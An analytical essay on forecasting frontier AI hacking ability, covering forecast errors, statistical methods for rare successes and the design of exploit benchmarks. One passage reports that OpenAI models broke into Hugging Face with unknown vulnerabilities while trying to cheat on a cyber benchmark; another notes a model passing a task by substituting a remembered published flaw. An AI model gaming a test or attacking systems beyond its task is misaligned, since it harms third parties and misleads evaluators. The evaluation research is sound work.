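The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked about METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

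| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other groups' medians.

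A simple trend line would have done better. Even counting only from the day the survey opened, a doubling time of 4.2 months raises 1.5 hours to about 6 by the end of December. The experts' median implies a doubling every seven months. If the date in their answer to the second question is the middle of 2030, that answer implies a doubling about every 21 months, so they seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. But the two medians needn't come from the same people, and some respondents may have doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks. That doubt is fair, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

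Part of the panel's mistake was about what existing models could already do. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and published its scores on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened, and only METR's measurement was missing. Respondents who started from the 1.5-hour baseline were using an outdated figure. Forecasters can reduce this error by checking which existing models are still untested before they predict a benchmark record.

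*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published a year earlier, was bolder about hacking but still late. In the scenario, the leading company's model is slightly worse than the best human hackers in February 2027, and thousands of copies can run at once. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers in the spring of 2026, nearly a year sooner. It would be unfair to score *AI 2027* like a median forecast, because it describes one possible course of events. But it was right to focus on hacking, and right that running copies in parallel would matter as much as individual skill.

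### Errors about outcomes

The forecasts of vulnerability counts were wrong in a different way. In mid-2026, FIRST projected 66,000 new CVEs for the year, about 18,000 more than in 2025. By 5 December, the increase over 2025 was already at least 61,000.

Some of the increase was already visible in the count when FIRST made its projection. A total of 66,000 averages 5,500 a month, and both March and April had exceeded that. The projection could therefore be right only if the other months averaged less than that, at a time when more organisations were getting access to the models.

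Better capability forecasts would not have been enough to predict real-world impact. Anthropic's index returned to its old slope after April, and a forecaster who predicted that in June would have been right. But monthly CVEs still more than doubled between June and October, while access to capable models widened. In biology, by contrast, forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did.

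Forecasters can sometimes predict what a model will be able to do but have little chance of predicting a specific incident. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI argued the next day that nobody should have been surprised that they could do it, since several independent benchmarks had shown models finding flaws and chaining exploits in realistic systems. Epoch AI was writing with hindsight, but the scores it cited predated the report. Those scores measured what a model could do with its safeguards off, and included no estimate of how likely one was to attack a real company unprompted, or when.

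### The exponent that didn't move

One outcome series in mathematics, the matrix-multiplication exponent, was flat until it ended. The exponent describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The school method takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. METR looked at discovery rates in several fields in August 2026 and saw no acceleration from AI in this one.

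Two months later OpenAI published a much faster method that AI had found. On 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Between 2012 and 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent by about 0.0015. At that pace, lowering it by the remaining 0.12 to reach 9/4 would have taken almost a thousand years.

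METR's observation was correct for August, but it would have been a mistake to treat a flat record as evidence that AI couldn't change it soon. A count of bugs may start to climb while models are still mediocre, whereas a record like this one doesn't change until somebody has the right idea. Forecasters can learn more about such outcomes by checking whether models are solving slightly easier problems of the same kind.

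Many specialists had also expected the true exponent to be 2. Someone who predicted in August that AI would soon prove this would have correctly judged what AI could do but been wrong about the exponent.

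## Reading the next version's abilities from the current one

A model that scores near zero can still show an ability once in several hundred attempts, and models with perfect scores can reach their answers in very different ways. Several methods use this information to predict what a later or larger model will do. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on benchmark questions, and the methods work best when developers train the next model much like the last one.

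### A few successes in hundreds of attempts

Opus 4.6 produced its two Firefox exploits in several hundred informal attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, according to Ben Asher and colleagues. A benchmark with one attempt per bug would probably have scored it zero. The two successes showed that the model already had some of the ability, so a forecaster could reasonably expect a better model to succeed more often.

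Two successes give only a rough estimate of how often the model can produce an exploit. If there were exactly 300 attempts, all independent and equally likely to succeed, the best estimate of the success rate would be 0.67%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 2.4%. Another 100 attempts would have an 8% chance of producing at least one exploit at the low end of that interval and a 91% chance at the high end. The expected cost per exploit could be from about $560 to $16,500.

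Some bugs are also easier to exploit than others. Suppose the model made the 300 attempts on 50 bugs, six on each. If it had a 0.67% chance of exploiting each bug on any attempt, 100 attempts at each would exploit about half of them. But if both successes came from one bug and the model had no chance with the rest, it would never exploit more than that one. Opus 4.6 seems to have been closer to the second case, since Anthropic later reported that the model could exploit only one of the bugs.

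Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, handle this problem by estimating how much difficulty varies between tasks. If a model solves task i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, then

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that progress across a whole benchmark is often slower and follows a power law, because some tasks have tiny success rates. Earlier researchers therefore plotted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, on logarithmic axes and extended a straight line through it. Kazdan and colleagues found that this works badly with few samples, partly because the power law may hold only at large k. They fit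 a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates and make more attempts on the hardest tasks. Their predictions matched the results of 10,000 attempts per task more closely than the older methods did. However, their method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from each failed exploit before trying again.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves safely in a small test will give dangerous answers once it receives far more prompts. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one response shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

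ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The statistics of extreme values suggest that the highest score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 in 100 have a p of at least 10⁻⁴ and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻². The exponent has halved from −4 to −2, and on a straight line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a p of about 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%.

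Jones and colleagues tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts would be to elicit that information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. The fit depends on only ten prompts and assumes that later prompts resemble those in the test.

The method also assumes that the model stays the same. If applied to Firefox crashes instead of prompts, it might have estimated how Opus 4.6 would do with 30,000 different crashes instead of 300, but not how Mythos Preview would do with the same 300.

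To forecast across models, researchers have to measure tiny success rates in several of them and extend the trend. PassUntil, a method from 2024, measures these rates by repeating each task until the model succeeds. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this method makes the chance of solving an individual task predictable from small models. But it can take a huge number of attempts. At the cost per attempt in the Firefox example, with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, each success would cost about $130,000. Longer tasks cost more. As van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues calculate in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 300 attempts would cost roughly $1 million or more.

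*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using fewer samples. Researchers alter the model to produce such answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct the estimate for the change. The method suits behaviour that safety training has suppressed. It would probably help less with exploits, because making a model more likely to attempt an exploit doesn't give it the skill to succeed.

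### Fine-tuning and hints

Researchers can also look for a hidden ability by training the current model on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after such fine-tuning, models began to do better than guessing at a stage where they otherwise could not. The more examples they trained on, the weaker the models that could do it. Snell and colleagues measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, which falls as models improve, and fitted

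performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where E = u × (log D)^v + w.

D is the number of training examples, E is the loss below which performance starts to rise, and B is the score from guessing. A, u, v and w are fitted constants. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted point where performance starts to rise for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On two of four benchmarks, they could predict when an ability would appear using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power it required. On the other two, they needed about half. OpenAI had forecast results across a thousandfold difference in computing power, but only for tasks on which the smaller models already had some success.

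Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would start to solve a harder set of coding problems at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They warned that their predictions might fail for models trained differently, and that fine-tuning might reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

Van Adrichem and colleagues extended the idea in November 2026 by giving models hints instead of training them. They reveal part of a worked solution, measure accuracy at each hint level H, and fit a single curve to all the results. In its simplest form the curve is

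accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of a model's size or training computation and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index. Setting H to zero predicts how a larger model will do without hints. On three benchmarks of mathematics and expert-level questions, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted without hints.

In one series, they used models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's training computation to predict its score on school maths problems, and came within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. This method predicted across a much larger gap in training computation than fine-tuning did, but this version of it also needed a stronger model to guide the weaker ones and several trained copies of most models. With one copy of each, the average error in that series tripled, from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

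In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of coding ability in base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. Base models usually can't operate an agent's tools, so they fail ordinary agent tests. The researchers replayed successful runs by stronger models and found the first step at which the code passed its tests. They then gave each base model everything up to that point. Three tests measured whether the model could finish the task, whether it could pick the right step from several options, and what probability it assigned to that step.

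Each test ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions later ranked on SWE-bench Verified, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 (1 means an identical order). For HumanEval, an older test of writing short programs, the correlation was −0.39. An accurate ranking could help a company choose which model to develop further, but it doesn't show how far apart the models will be, so the top-ranked model could bring a slight improvement or a jump.

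Hints and replayed runs both require an existing solution to the task. A leading laboratory has no stronger model to supply one, but human experts or its own model's rare successes might. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run as a hint for agents, but they tested only questions that a model answers in a single response.

### How models solve easy tasks

Even when two models solve every task, one may solve them more skilfully. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested whether such differences predict performance on harder tasks. It used transcripts, which are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

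The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for the next. A task counted as easy if the three best reference models all solved it, and hard otherwise. One of those three models acted as a judge, comparing two correct solutions to the same easy task and predicting which came from the more capable model. The researchers first had it compare reference models with each other to measure how its predictions related to known differences in ability. They then used its comparisons between new and reference models to estimate each new model's ability on the hard tasks, and checked the estimates against actual results.

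The main test covered 16 models with downloadable weights from late 2025 and early 2026. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates.

| Field | Tests include | Scores only | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | AIME, MMLU-Pro | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybench, InterCode-CTF | 1.39 | 0.26 |
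| All four | | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3, but this overstates the practical gain. The typical error, which is the square root of that figure, fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 to 0.5 units, on a scale where the 16 models' coding abilities spanned nearly 3 units. The scores-only baseline was also easy to beat, because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous group, which amounts to assuming no progress. A simple trend line would have been a stronger baseline.

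Weaker models could still fail some of the "easy" tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model had solved, pairwise judging cut the squared error by about half overall and by 60% in cybersecurity. This stricter test is the better guide to a case like Cybench in April 2026, when Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%.

The method failed badly on the first five reasoning models in the study, which date from early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three other models from the same half-year. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37. The new models seem to have solved problems in a different way, so the judges' preferences no longer matched their ability. A large gain in ability does not explain the failure by itself, because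 in the main test the error didn't grow as models moved further beyond the best reference model.

Those preferences may be unreliable. In one published example, the judge preferred a physics answer with a full derivation to a brief one, and overlooked a false statement in the derivation. A capable model that answers briefly might therefore look weaker than it is.

This method estimates only performance on harder benchmark tasks. The study did not compare its results with bugs fixed, code merged or any other outcome outside testing. The method also needs transcripts from the new model, so nobody can use it before that model exists.

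### Snapshots of an unfinished model

During training, a developer can run the same tests on successive snapshots of a model and extrapolate the results to the end of the run. This is the most direct preview, but a model can change a lot between an early snapshot and the finished version. The early snapshot of Mythos Preview, for example, was only about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the earlier trend and that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, so a forecast that assumed the finished model would match the snapshot would have underestimated its lead by more than half.

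Comparing two versions of a model is rarely enough to measure how fast it is improving. AISI tried two versions of Mythos Preview on its 32-step network attack, and the later one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least that much by chance nearly one time in five. AISI's other results make a real improvement more likely, but they don't show how fast it happened.

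Some abilities may not improve steadily enough to extrapolate. In the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, abilities appeared at a different point in each training run, and at the smallest sizes some copies never learned to continue a repeated sequence. If much larger models behave similarly, a series of failed tests doesn't rule out success at the next snapshot.

### The next Claude model, as seen from February 2026

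All of these methods apply a relationship measured on existing models to a new or unfinished model. If the developer changes how it trains models, that relationship may no longer hold. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's above-trend gain to a change of this kind, particular advances by its researchers. The methods are therefore least reliable for the releases most likely to cause a jump, and the case of the reasoning models suggests that they would underestimate those releases.

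The results Anthropic published in February included only weak evidence of rare successes. Opus 4.6 failed all thirty attempts at each of two exploitation challenges, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9.5% on each, so readers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or succeeded rarely. The two Firefox exploits became public only on 6 March.

Anthropic could also have run the Firefox test on Opus 4.5 to see how fast the success rate was growing, but 300 attempts would have been too few. If Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice, the difference could easily have been luck. When two equally good models have two successes between them, there is a one in four chance that both belong to the newer model. With 3,000 attempts and 20 successes, the 95% interval for the success rate would narrow to between 0.4% and 1.0%, at a cost of about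 $40,000 per model. Even then, Anthropic would have had to predict the next change from only one earlier change between versions.

Anthropic could also have tried fine-tuning, using the method Snell and colleagues published in 2024. Training Opus 4.6 on a few hundred worked exploits might have shown that the ability was close, but it would not have shown how much a new training method would add. Outsiders couldn't try this because they didn't have the model's weights.

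The hint, replay and transcript studies didn't appear until October and November, so a fair back-test can't use them. But once Anthropic had the early Mythos Preview on 24 February, its staff could have done a simple comparison of the model's Cybench transcripts with those of Opus 4.6, and might have seen a difference that the scores didn't show. They could also have tested further snapshots to see whether the model's cyber skills were still improving. Outsiders didn't have the transcripts or the snapshots.

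Most of these options involve exploits or competition-style challenges rather than finding bugs. Opus 4.6 already found ordinary bugs regularly, so a search for rare successes would have had to look at harder ones, such as sandbox escapes. The number of those found per thousand attempts would have been a better baseline for what happened in April than the exploit results were.

A forecaster inside Anthropic could have predicted the next model's success rate on exploits by starting from the interval of 0.08% to 2.4% and assuming that the odds of success would be 2 to 100 times as high, which would have given a range of about 0.2% to 71%. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of trials in the later formal test, although the conditions differed. The range would have been too wide to help decide how many engineers to assign, but it would have been a good reason to prepare for a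 model that could write exploits routinely.

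## Choosing evaluations that track real outcomes

A forecaster needs a test that exists before the outcome and changes by about as much as the outcome does. No public cyber test met both conditions in early 2026. Someone who designs or buys a test for the next model can do better, but each improvement costs money and can fail in a different way.

The most basic choice is what to measure. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, the skill behind the Firefox result. The best new tests measured how well models exploit vulnerabilities instead.

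### Two exploit tests that came too late

ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May 2026, more than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump. They are still useful examples of evaluation design because they separated models that had tied on older tests.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, then has 300 turns to exploit the flaw. Each turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. Software checks for 16 separate abilities, grouped into five tiers, ranging from running the faulty code to taking full control of the program.

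*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. It gets full credit if it retrieves a protected code and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw, and no credit otherwise.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, but on ExploitGym Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157. That tenfold rise is close to the twelvefold rise in Firefox bugs, but the match may be a coincidence, because ExploitGym gives the model the flaw and Mozilla needed a model to find it. The ratio also depends on what counts as a solve. If any route to the protected code counts, Opus 4.6 solved 36 tasks and Mythos Preview solved 226, a factor of 6.3. When Wang and colleagues repeated the solved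 tasks with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and Opus 4.6 solved none.

### Leave headroom, but not a score of zero

The best current model should fail most of the tasks in a new test, but not all of them, because a score of zero doesn't show how close the model came to solving them.

A benchmark can run out of headroom quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench less than four months after the benchmark came out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), exposure to old flaws may have inflated that score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

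OpenAI and the testing company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many of the same tests. The scores below come from the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.1 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
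| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| ExploitGym, updated version | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| FrontierCyber (real systems) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 2.5 |
| ExploitBench, June–August flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 |
| Sandbox Bench (software similar to OpenAI's own) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 10 |

The ratios range from 1.1 to 10 for the same two models, and they are mostly larger where the older model scored lower. This is partly because a score of 79% can't rise by more than a factor of 1.3, while a score near zero can rise tenfold with a few more successes. If GPT-5.6 Sol had solved two Sandbox Bench tasks instead of one, the ratio would have been 5 instead of 10. A buyer can get a large ratio by choosing hard enough tasks, so a good test should cover several levels of difficulty and report the counts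 at each.

Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw, so some of the hard tasks may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates a ceiling of 65%, which would leave GPT-6 Astra, at 42.4%, about 23 points of room to improve. Paying experts to prove that each task has a solution would establish the ceiling, but it would be expensive, and their solutions might leak into training data.

### Record how far each attempt got

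A graded ladder gives credit for partial progress. The ExploitBench results below show on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

| Tier | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 21 | 24 | 37 |
| Gained controlled access inside V8's sandbox | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| Gained access outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 21 |
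| Took control of the program | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Mythos Preview would have looked 1.5 times as successful as Opus 4.7 on a test that ended at triggering the flaw, and would have scored 18 to Opus 4.7's zero on one that counted only full control. The ladder also shows that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both stopped at the sandbox. Forecasters can use such a result to identify which barrier to watch, but not to predict when a model will cross it.

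The forecaster has to decide in advance which tier corresponds to the outcome. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, links the tiers to what defenders do. A crash usually leads to a routine request for a fix, while full control calls for an immediate patch. Predicting Firefox fixes would need different tiers, such as a suspected flaw, a reproducible crash, a maintainer's confirmation and a shipped fix.

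Ladders take a lot of work to build. Lee and Brumley added about 1,000 lines of checking code to V8's test program, and another engine would need its own. Averaging the rungs can also mislead, because every model reaches the lowest rung easily by reading the patch, which narrows the gap between models' averages. Developers can also train models on the rungs. Bugcrowd sells training environments for the same skills, and a model trained on those skills may climb the ladder without improving as much elsewhere.

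### Use targets with no published answer

A model may solve a task partly from memory when the flaw is already public. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark released in June 2026, avoids this by using current phones, databases and online services. Each task sets an objective, such as reading a protected file, and the model must work out how to reach it. A hidden value proves success, and other markers show partial progress. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July that Wiz and Vals AI were developing tests of similar offensive operations. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a separate measure of the real impact of getting past a model's safeguards.

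Nobody knows how hard a live target is until a model has tried it. Irregular labels tasks in advance by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" tasks, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones, so the labels were almost no guide to difficulty for that model. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively, also doing better on "hard" tasks than on "medium" ones.

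A new finding doesn't always mean a new ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. An evaluator who tested only the new model would have overestimated the improvement.

Several research groups published cheaper designs in September and October:

- *SWE-Test* (2026) doesn't use a list of known flaws, because nobody knows every flaw in a program and the share of known ones found is therefore a biased score. The model has to produce an input that makes a real program run a specified branch of its code, which sometimes exposes a real bug.
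- *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) rebuilds 132 recent flaws in the logic of applications and removes names and other clues that a model might recognise.
- *CWE-bench* (2026) has agents find and repair unlabelled flaws. A repair counts only if it blocks the exploit and the program still works. The benchmark has 100 public tasks and keeps another 150 private.
- *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) includes flaws that its researchers had reported privately and that were still unpatched when they tested the models.

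CWE-bench comes closest to the Firefox outcome because it counts repairs. Maintainers could still reject patches that pass the benchmark's checks, as they did with about half the passing patches in METR's study of SWE-bench.

Recent dates alone don't rule out that a model is recalling its training data. *MobileCybench* (2026) compared the publication dates of flaws with the models' training cutoffs. It found that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes used a flaw that had been public for more than two years before the model's cutoff, so the model had built a real exploit without discovering a new flaw.

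Live targets also require equipment, experts and time to report the flaws to vendors. Any realistic exploit test must also be contained, which adds to its cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running ExploitGym.

### Hold the harness and the budget fixed

Lee and Brumley ran each model in a plain harness and again in one that sent it reminders, for example to submit its work before time ran out. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained access inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8. A team that changed its harness and its model together could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

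Two RAND studies show how large the combined effect can be. In the first, any advantage that AI tools gave people on hacking challenges was small enough to be due to chance. The second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that Sonnet and Opus 4.6, running in an agent harness, solved all of the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

The evaluator must also decide whether to limit turns, time or spending. Lee and Brumley limited turns because time limits penalise models on slow servers and spending limits penalise expensive ones. But under the same turn limit, a Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average, almost seven times as much as an Opus 4.7 run at $30. An organisation that wants to know what its own security budget will buy should give each model the same spending limit.

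Any limit can hold back one model more than another. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the June–August version of ExploitBench with a 300-turn limit, but 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With the higher score, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over Sol falls from a factor of 7.1 to 3.4.

The safest approach is to run both versions in the old harness and again in the best one available. This doubles the cost, but the old harness isolates the model's contribution, and the best one is closer to what users will have. The FrontierCyber results for GPT-5.6 Sol use only the best harness, so they suit a forecast of outcomes but can't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

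### Plot success against the budget

Testing models at a single time limit can hide a difference that appears when users give them more time. Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six for two models. Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview was still solving more when time ran out. The gap between them therefore grew with the time allowed, and a test limited to a few minutes would have missed much of it.

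AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated networks and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau. Such a curve has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget),

so every tenfold increase in budget adds b points. Suppose an old model has a = 5 and b = 5, a new one has a = 5 and b = 15, and the budget is in dollars. They tie at $1 a task. At $10 the new model scores 20 and the old one 10, and at $10,000 the scores are 65 and 25. An evaluator who tested only at $1 would see no progress, while a well-funded project such as Mozilla's could see a large change.

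One long run can supply the whole curve if the evaluator records when each success occurs. Even so, Wang and colleagues tested only two models for six hours because of the cost. A straight line on a logarithmic scale may also bend beyond the largest budget tested, and it must bend as scores approach the maximum. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, told Axios that new benchmarks should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. Readers can get this from the curve by looking up the budget at which each model reaches a given score.

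### Count the cost of checking

A bug discovery test should measure confirmed bugs per hour of checking as well as the total number confirmed, because reviewers' time limits how many bugs a project can fix. Suppose an old model submits 100 reports, of which 20 are real, and a new one submits 40, of which 30 are real. If each report takes an hour to check, the new model raises the number of confirmed bugs per hour from 0.2 to 0.75, although it finds only 1.5 times as many real bugs.

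Automatic checks are easy to repeat and can be hard to fool. ExploitBench reruns each exploit under three randomised conditions and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that relied on a fixed value, and none earned credit. But automatic graders can be wrong. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash.

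AI judges can handle less clear-cut cases. In ExploitGym, two judges agreed on 294 of 313 solved tasks, and people settled the rest. When experts labelled 58 solutions, one judge agreed with every label and the other, Claude, wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated flaws. Claude was the only judge for the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview runs, so their totals may be slightly too high. This error rate wouldn't erase a tenfold difference, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

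### Run a small field pilot

The most direct evidence comes from a pilot with an organisation that can confirm the new model's results. Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview was a very large pilot of this kind. To measure the difference between versions, the organisation should run the old and new models on the same copy of its code with the same harness and budget, and reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote each report.

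Published accounts usually don't measure how much one model version improves on another. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, and Amazon's cloud division said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. A forecaster can't calculate a ratio between versions from either statement.

A pilot can be too small to estimate the improvement precisely. If the old model finds 5 confirmed bugs and the new one finds 15, the estimated ratio is 3, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 10.5, assuming the bugs are independent. With 20 and 60 confirmed bugs, the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 5.3. If half of all reports are real and each takes two hours to check, confirming those 80 bugs means checking 160 reports, which takes one engineer 320 hours, or eight weeks.

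There was time for a pilot before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had an early version for six weeks, and the first Firefox search with Opus 4.6 took only two. But the choice of partner could have determined the result, so a pilot should include both a project with many old bugs, like Firefox, and one that other AI tools have already searched, like curl.

### How the types compare

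The table compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, except where it names another model. The Firefox measures rose by a factor of about 3 to 13 between those two versions.

| Type of evaluation | Did it exist before the jump? | Did it still separate the models? | Did it move in proportion to the outcome? | What did it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzles (Cybench) | yes | no | no, both scored 100% | little: under $20 for RAND's similar set |
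| Reproducing described flaws (CyberGym) | yes | partly | no, about 1.2-fold | 1,507 runs |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | yes | yes | steps 1.4-fold, completions from zero to 3 in 10 | thousands of dollars per attempt |
| Pass-or-fail exploits (ExploitGym) | no | yes | tenfold, but for a different skill | about $20,000 for Opus 4.6 |
| Graded exploits (ExploitBench) | no | yes | 1- to 3-fold on the lower tiers against Opus 4.7, from zero on the top two | about $25,000 for Mythos Preview |
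| Finding flaws with a fixed harness (OSS-Fuzz) | inside Anthropic | yes | roughly, 2.2- to 4-fold | about 7,000 runs |
| Live systems (FrontierCyber) | no | yes, for later models | unknown | equipment and expert review |
| Field pilot | yes, with Opus 4.6 | yes | measures the outcome itself | model fees and weeks of staff time |

The best way to forecast how many bugs will be fixed would be a discovery test with a fixed harness, plus a small pilot to relate its score to confirmed bugs. An exploit test is better for forecasting attacks.

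### Hindsight, vanishing bugs and selective publication

The right test is easy to pick after the event. ExploitGym rose tenfold with Mythos Preview but only 1.4-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. New CVEs also rose 1.4-fold between August and October 2026, but with eight tests to choose from, one was likely to match some outcome by chance. The same problem affects most of the table's fourth column. Forecasters can avoid it by naming the test, the outcome and the expected relationship between them before the next release, and by keeping the failures in the record.

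Results on live targets are hard to repeat because vendors fix the bugs. Irregular therefore saves a dated snapshot of every system and its settings, and compares only models tested on the same snapshot at the same time. It doesn't treat June and September results as comparable, even on the same snapshot, because someone may have published a solution in between. These rules allow a comparison between two versions, but to track a longer trend, the evaluator has to rerun the previous model in every round, which is possible only while its developer still offers it.

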